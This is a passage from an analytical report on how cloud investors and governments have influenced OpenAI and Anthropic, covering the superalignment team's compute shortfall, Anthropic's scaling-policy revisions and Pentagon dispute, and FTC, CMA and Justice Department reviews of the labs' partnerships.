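The 20% and the 1% or 2% are shares of different totals, so they can't be compared directly. If OpenAI meant 5% a year of the compute it owned in July 2023, and its total compute then grew quickly, the shortfall was much smaller than it looks, though the team still had reason to expect more than it got. On the most lenient reading, OpenAI could have kept its word by giving the team most of the promised compute in the fourth year, but the team did not last that long.

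OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, when Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By late August, several more safety researchers and co-founder John Schulman had also left, according to Fortune (2024).

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Brockman publicly thanked Leike and said that OpenAI had to keep raising the standard of its safety work. They emphasized testing models in development more than theories about how to control future ones. That is a defensible research strategy, but it differs from the one OpenAI had announced the previous summer.

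Five US senators then asked OpenAI whether it would honour the 20% commitment and, if not, what percentage it was spending on safety. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would honour it and had always meant the compute for safety work across the company rather than for one team. Altman repeated this in a post on 1 August 2024, according to NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*.

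The original announcement partly supports Kwon, because OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute to superalignment. But OpenAI also described the new team's work as an addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. If OpenAI now counts all its safety work towards the 20%, it is including work that it treated as separate in 2023.

The documented refusals came from OpenAI's own managers. The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this. If the researchers were right, the pressure came from customers, because OpenAI was using all the chips it could get to run ChatGPT. There is no mention in these accounts of Microsoft asking for the team's compute.

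Microsoft may still have contributed in two ways. Its exclusive contract kept OpenAI from relieving the shortage with another provider's chips. Microsoft also helped Altman return in November 2023, and five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems grew worse after that, when Sutskever, the team's most powerful advocate, stopped working at the company. But another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Microsoft also had no apparent interest in this particular team.

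### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, each with stricter protection against misuse and theft of the model. If a model became capable enough to need the next level, Anthropic had to put the new safeguards in place. The original text "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards are not ready in time, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

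Anthropic revised the details several times before it changed the pledge. In October 2024 it admitted to several small breaches, including finishing a round of tests three days late, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for the third safety level so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision in its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026), but it first applied the third level to a model that same month, so it had relaxed the standard just as it needed to meet it.

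Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the automatic pause. It separated the safeguards Anthropic would adopt on its own from a stricter set it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised to publish safety goals, which it called "nonbinding", and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Outside experts would review the reports in some circumstances.

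Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high, and longer laboratory trials ended only after more powerful models had come out.
- **Politics.** Governments, especially in Washington, had put competitiveness and growth ahead of AI safety.
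- **Safeguards that no company could provide alone.** The research organisation RAND had concluded that it was "currently not possible" to protect a model from the most capable states' top-priority operations.

The first reason justifies better tests, but it does not by itself justify dropping the pause. Until then, Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards in uncertain cases, and it could have continued to do so. The third reason is more serious, because under the old policy a future model that needed protection from the most capable states might have forced Anthropic to stop for years. Anthropic said it could have avoided this by writing easy standards for the higher levels, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. Still, the pledge to pause was meant precisely for when a model had outgrown the available safeguards.

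Elsewhere, Anthropic was more direct about competition, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider quoted by Firstpost. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". If Anthropic stopped and nobody else did, companies that Anthropic considers less careful would release the same dangerous models slightly later. This argument is reasonable, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge.

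Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee and Amodei's brother-in-law, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a large voluntary pause had never been one of the policy's core goals. He had hoped that companies' policies would become a minimum standard for regulation. But a commenter on another copy of his post said Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy to them as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. Both accounts may be accurate, since Karnofsky was describing what he had hoped to achieve and the employees what Anthropic had promised.

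Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments. He preferred that it do so openly rather than break them silently later or change the policy just before releasing a model. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI never announced that it was abandoning its compute promise, so outsiders learned of the shortfall from people who worked there.

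When Anthropic dropped the pledge in February, it blamed competitors and governments and did not mention its investors. It probably would not have mentioned them even if they had complained. Google had a reason to dislike the pledge, since a long pause could make Anthropic miss the revenue targets in the agreement Anthropic signed in March. The agreement and the decision to drop the pledge may be unrelated, and there is no sign that Google asked for the change.

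The investors also contribute to the competition that Anthropic complained about, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon each back one of its main rivals as well as Anthropic itself. Without these investors, Anthropic would still have competitors, including Chinese labs, but it might have felt less pressure to keep up.

Later revisions restored some oversight but not the pledge. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but it had always been free to do so, and critics had wanted an obligation. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to request outside reviews of its risk reports, approve the reviewers and receive regular briefings. The second change is more useful because it lets the trustees get independent advice on what Anthropic tells them. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July.

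### The Pentagon dispute

In the same week that Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, it refused to drop two restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. At the end of February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products.

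The government was both a customer and a regulator in this dispute, which made its pressure unusually strong. Unlike an ordinary customer, it could declare a supplier a security risk as well as take its business elsewhere. Anthropic's defence contract was worth up to $200 million, a little over 1% of its annualized revenue at the time. The security-risk label was potentially much more expensive, because defence contractors might also have to stop using Claude.

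Anthropic's refusal did not keep advanced AI from the Pentagon, because its competitors reached their own agreements. Anthropic had justified ending its pledge to pause with a similar argument, that a restriction achieves less when competitors do not follow it. It may have held firm this time because it could lose the Pentagon's business and still train its next model, whereas a long pause would have threatened the whole company. A restriction on how customers use Claude is also much easier to define than the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to train.

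Google and Amazon, already large investors in Anthropic, put in about another $15 billion over the next two months. None of the publicly known conditions concerns relations with the Pentagon. The cloud companies also kept selling Claude to other customers.

Continued funding does not show that investors supported Anthropic's position. Google, Amazon and Microsoft had their own agreements with the Pentagon and stood to gain government business that Anthropic lost. They may also have privately urged Amodei to compromise, since the label threatened the value of their shares in Anthropic. They could not vote to make Anthropic accept the Pentagon's terms, but they could have delayed new investments until it did. They had little financial reason to do so, because Anthropic's annualized revenue more than doubled between February and April.

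## What competition authorities found in the partnerships

Competition authorities can make companies hand over confidential contracts and internal documents. Between December 2023 and March 2025, American and British officials used that power to examine how Microsoft, Amazon and Google dealt with OpenAI and Anthropic. They were looking for harm to competition, which is a separate question from how much an investor influences a lab. A cloud provider could withhold chips from a lab's rivals without interfering with the lab itself, or interfere with the lab without harming anyone else. But much of the evidence the officials collected is relevant to both questions.

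### The FTC's study

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They had 45 days to reply, according to Akin's *FTC Launches Inquiry into Generative AI Investments and Partnerships* (2024). The agency used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information without a specific law-enforcement purpose. It asked how far each company could influence its partner's product launches, prices and hiring.

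The FTC's five commissioners voted unanimously to let the staff publish their report in January 2025. The staff blacked out or anonymised the companies' secrets, so readers often learn that "at least one" partnership contained a term but not which one. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

| Subject | What the staff found | Whom it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation and control | Some partners could advise the lab's managers or get advance notice of important decisions | The lab |
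| Required spending | Labs had to spend much of the investment on the partner's cloud | The lab |
| Switching costs | Contracts, software and specialised chips made it hard to leave | The lab |
| Confidential information | Partners saw models, methods, finances and customer numbers | Both |
| Shared staff | Engineers from one company could work inside the other | Both |
| Access to chips and talent | Partners might have less to offer other AI developers | Rivals |

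The consultation rights are weak evidence of influence, because the FTC staff found that companies used them to very different degrees. The staff also noted that one person had sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years. This was Reid Hoffman, who left OpenAI's board in 2023. Microsoft had no seat of its own on that board, and Hoffman probably did not get his seat through Microsoft, because he had been an early donor to OpenAI.

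In at least one partnership, a rule about product releases affected the lab more directly. The lab had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold through its own API, so it could not release a new model on its own service first or attract customers there with a much better one. The lab is unlikely to have chosen this restriction itself, so the rule is good evidence that the partner shaped how the lab sold its models. It does not show that the partner affected which models the lab built.

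One cloud company had said publicly that separate teams negotiated its investment and its cloud contract. But in an internal document, a cloud company listed the chance to win a large cloud commitment as its first reason for a partnership. According to another document, building data centres for a lab carried little risk because, if the lab ran out of money, the cloud company could use the equipment itself or rent it to somebody else.

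The partners also learned a great deal about the labs. One received weekly revenue figures, and another, quoted by the FTC staff, described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. A company in the study worried about cloud providers "cloning" their partners' research. Sharing this information can weaken a lab's bargaining position, because its supplier knows how much compute it needs and what it can afford. It can also hurt rival cloud providers, which cannot buy the same information.

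Embedded engineers were one way to pass on such knowledge. At least one partnership let employees spend most of their time working with the other company, and a respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for sharing technical know-how. Microsoft's right to place staff inside OpenAI fits this description. Cloud engineers also helped the labs fix technical problems. The staff report gives no example of an embedded engineer changing a lab's research plans.

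The staff used OpenAI's move to Azure as an example of how slow changing clouds can be. OpenAI agreed to the move in July 2019 and was still changing some public code for it 17 months later. That code was for GPT-2, by then an old model, so OpenAI may have left it until last. The staff's evidence about chips is stronger. Amazon and Google rent out their own AI chips only through their own clouds, so a lab that leaves may have to rewrite software as well as move its data.

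The evidence that the partnerships harmed rivals was weaker. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve "a growing number of startups" that needed chips for short periods. Labs also received larger discounts than some that the cloud companies advertised, although the staff could not compare them with the discounts other customers negotiated privately. A company that owns part of a lab has a motive to favor it over the lab's competitors, but chips were so scarce that startups would have had too few anyway. The staff described no case of a cloud provider refusing chips to a lab's rival to protect its investment.

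### Two commissioners' objections

Swift, Vasant and Miller (2025) write in *Microsoft, Google, Amazon tie-ups with AI firms raise regulatory concerns, FTC says* that the FTC released the report on the last working day before Republicans took over its leadership. The FTC's two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported publishing it but dissented from the section on the partnerships' possible effects.

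*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry. FTC staff had written that analyzing competition was beyond the study's scope. Ferguson told readers to skip the section containing those conclusions or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He feared that hasty regulation would strangle AI or drive it abroad, but he also wanted the FTC to stop large technology companies from controlling AI developers to protect themselves from competition.

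Ferguson's criticism is fair where the staff speculated about rivals, but it weakens their findings about the labs much less. Most of those findings come from contracts and internal documents described elsewhere in the report, and he said those parts added "valuable insights".

Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, agreed with him and suggested also studying whether contracts between these companies contained terms or design requirements that would restrict free speech in products for the public. Such a term would be a very direct form of influence because it could let a partner decide what a model may say. She gave no example of one, but wrote that the report left "no doubt" about the significant roles of Google, Amazon and Microsoft in shaping AI products.

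### The British test of material influence

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships under merger law. It can review only deals that bring two businesses under common ownership or control. In 2024 the target also needed UK sales of more than £70 million, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. The CMA normally has four months to act after a merger takes place or the important facts become known, whichever is later.

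This law defines "control" unusually broadly, with three levels. At the lowest level, an investor has material influence, meaning it can affect the other company's commercial policy. If it can determine that policy, it has de facto control, even without most of the votes. The highest level is a controlling interest, such as a majority of the votes. An investor that moves up a level can trigger a new review.

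Material influence over a company may come from votes, board seats, or money or supplies that the company cannot do without. According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), officials may also consider whether a company would avoid a strategy because it expected a conflict with the investor. The test can therefore cover managers who give way before the investor asks, though officials would still need evidence that they had done so.

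| | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic | Microsoft and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA first asked for comments | 24 April 2024 | 30 July 2024 | 8 December 2023 |
| Decision | 27 September 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 5 March 2025 |
| Material influence | Left undecided | No | Yes, since 2019 |
| Why the CMA could not review it | UK sales and market share were too small | No material influence | No rise to de facto control |

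The CMA decided the Amazon case on size. According to its *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Anthropic's UK sales were below £70 million, and the CMA found no product for which the two companies together accounted for a quarter of supply. It therefore did not need to decide how much influence Amazon had, but it said that Amazon's rights to advise Anthropic on significant business issues could contribute to material influence.

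Amazon also had a right to early notice if another company might take control of Anthropic, so that it could make a counteroffer. This would have helped Amazon compete for Anthropic but would not have let it block a sale. The CMA disclosed the right in its *Summary of phase 1 decision* but redacted it from the full version.

An October 2022 side letter gave Google a similar right to advise Anthropic's managers. The CMA learned of these rights only in April 2024, while looking into Amazon. It decided they did not give Google material influence. Google had no votes or board seat, its contracts for compute and distribution were not exclusive, and other investors had the same or similar consultation rights. Officials also searched many internal documents for other signs of influence.

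The last of those points about Google's rights is the least convincing, because two investors can both influence a company, though the point is stronger when their interests conflict. The decision also concerned a much smaller relationship than today's. According to public reports at the time, Google's investment was about $2.55 billion and Anthropic's cloud commitment was $3 billion or more. Anthropic has since promised Google a minimum about 40 times as large as that commitment.

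### What the CMA found at OpenAI

Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA therefore had to decide whether that influence had since become de facto control, perhaps when Microsoft helped Altman return in November 2023.

According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in those events. Officials thought that Altman might not have got his job back without Microsoft, but that OpenAI's managers and staff had also put pressure on the board. They called Microsoft's part in choosing the new directors indirect and "not decisive". That may understate Microsoft's influence a little, since neither of the candidates it rejected joined the board.

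The contracts gave Microsoft more power than it used. Until 2023 it had the right to appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit, but never did. The 2019 agreements also made Microsoft solely responsible for selling new technology that came out of the partnership, until a new agreement in 2021 allowed OpenAI to sell some of it. OpenAI had already opened its API in 2020, so either Microsoft had agreed to an exception or the rule was narrower than it appears in the CMA's short description. Either way, the rule fits OpenAI's original plan to leave sales to Microsoft.

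Supplying compute gave Microsoft more day-to-day influence. The CMA found that Microsoft could use its control of OpenAI's compute supply to put significant pressure on the lab. The arrangement had also made it harder for OpenAI to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. The CMA concluded that Microsoft used its influence to try to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial aims.

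In early 2023, for example, OpenAI spoke to Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with one of Microsoft's products. The collaboration did not happen, and that company built its own product with OpenAI's API. The published decision is too heavily redacted to show whether Microsoft objected. A Microsoft executive later testified that Microsoft had never refused a request from OpenAI, but that could be true even if OpenAI had dropped plans after such a conversation.

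OpenAI changed its account during the CMA's inquiry. It first said that Microsoft did not have even material influence over it, but by September 2024 it was listing five critical inputs that gave Microsoft leverage, with examples of how Microsoft had used them. By then OpenAI was seeking looser terms and stood to gain from making Microsoft look powerful. But the CMA also relied on the companies' internal documents, which showed Microsoft influencing OpenAI's commercial plans.

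Other evidence suggested that OpenAI was independent of Microsoft. OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue. It competed for Microsoft's customers with a version of ChatGPT for large companies. It also raised money from new investors and made a deal with Apple, which Microsoft does not seem to have opposed. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI, but that Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's commercial policy.

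### How influence escaped a merger review

The CMA never reviewed the influence it found Microsoft had over OpenAI. In 2019 it saw no reason to investigate Microsoft's first investment, because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. When Microsoft told the CMA about its $10 billion investment in February 2023, officials decided that Microsoft had probably had material influence since 2019 and that the new agreement did not change this. By December 2023 it was too late to review the original deal, so the CMA could review only a further increase in control.

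In January 2025, while the CMA was still investigating the partnership, Microsoft gave up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's compute. The CMA cited OpenAI's reduced dependence on Microsoft when it closed the case six weeks later. The law firm Macfarlanes points to these changes and the large number of documents to explain why a question about jurisdiction took 15 months. The inquiry may have given Microsoft another reason to give up some exclusivity, but OpenAI's need for more compute was probably enough reason on its own.

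Merger law is poorly suited to investigating this kind of influence because it tests whether control of a company has changed. A cloud provider can gain influence gradually, as a lab buys more compute and adapts its software to the provider's chips, without crossing a legal threshold. A lab may also give up a customer or product to keep its supplier happy while making every other decision itself. The CMA said that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

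### The proposal to make Google sell its stake

The US Justice Department came closest to breaking up one of the partnerships, in a case about web search. Federal judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In November the department proposed draft remedies that included making Google sell its investments in AI companies, which might become its competitors in search.

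Anthropic opposed the sale. In February 2025 it told the court that losing Google's investment would give OpenAI and Microsoft an advantage, Godoy reported for Reuters. According to the filing, quoted by the law firm Mintz (2025), a forced sale would also lower Anthropic's market value and hurt its ability to develop products, causing "the very injury to competition" that the government wanted to prevent.

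The US Department of Justice dropped the demand on 7 March 2025. Verdict reports that the department wanted to avoid unintended consequences for the AI industry and instead asked that Google notify competition authorities before making such investments. The department kept other parts of its original plan, including a ban on Google paying partners to promote its search engine (US Department of Justice, 2025).

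Anthropic had a good argument at the time, because a large shareholder that must sell by a deadline usually gets a poor price, which makes it harder for the company to raise money from others. Its opposition to a forced sale shows that it valued Google's money, but doesn't show that Google told it what to say. Google had no votes, so a sale would have ended only its financial interest in a potential competitor, and Anthropic would still have rented Google's chips.

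In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to order Google to sell its Chrome browser, a sale the Justice Department had continued to seek. Google kept its Anthropic shares and later bought many more.

### What authorities have done since

American policy became less favourable to the FTC study soon after its publication. Ferguson became the agency's chair in January 2025. In August, Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) called the report's significance uncertain, because the Trump administration's emphasis on AI innovation seemed to be changing the FTC's priorities. The report still has some value as evidence because a later investigation could start from the contract terms it describes.

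The European Commission reached a similar conclusion before Britain did. In June 2024 its competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, said that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, so EU merger rules did not apply. EU law requires "decisive influence", a higher standard than Britain's "material influence". Vestager said that officials would ask more about the partnership's exclusive terms. France's competition authority had begun examining investments in AI labs in February 2024, according to the FTC staff.

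European authorities have since focused more on the cloud companies. In July 2025 the CMA finished a long investigation of cloud services and recommended considering special rules for Amazon and Microsoft. That November the European Commission began examining whether AWS and Azure should face the obligations that EU law places on the most powerful digital platforms. Rules that make it easier to switch cloud providers would help a lab somewhat, but the lab would still be bound by a promise to spend $110 billion and would still have to rewrite its software to use another company's chips.

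In June 2026 Britain's CMA also required Google to let news publishers opt out of its AI-generated search summaries and stop it from training models on their articles, according to the British Copyright Council. The requirement protects publishers by directly limiting what Google may do with its models, but it does not make DeepMind more independent.

If the CMA looked at Anthropic again, the company's UK sales would probably now be high enough to meet the threshold for a merger review. Parliament raised that threshold to £100 million a year in 2025, but at Anthropic's rate of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the UK would need to account for only about 0.2% of sales to exceed it. The CMA would still have to show that Amazon or Google had recently gained more control over Anthropic. More non-voting shares would probably not be enough, but greater dependence on one company's compute might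 be.
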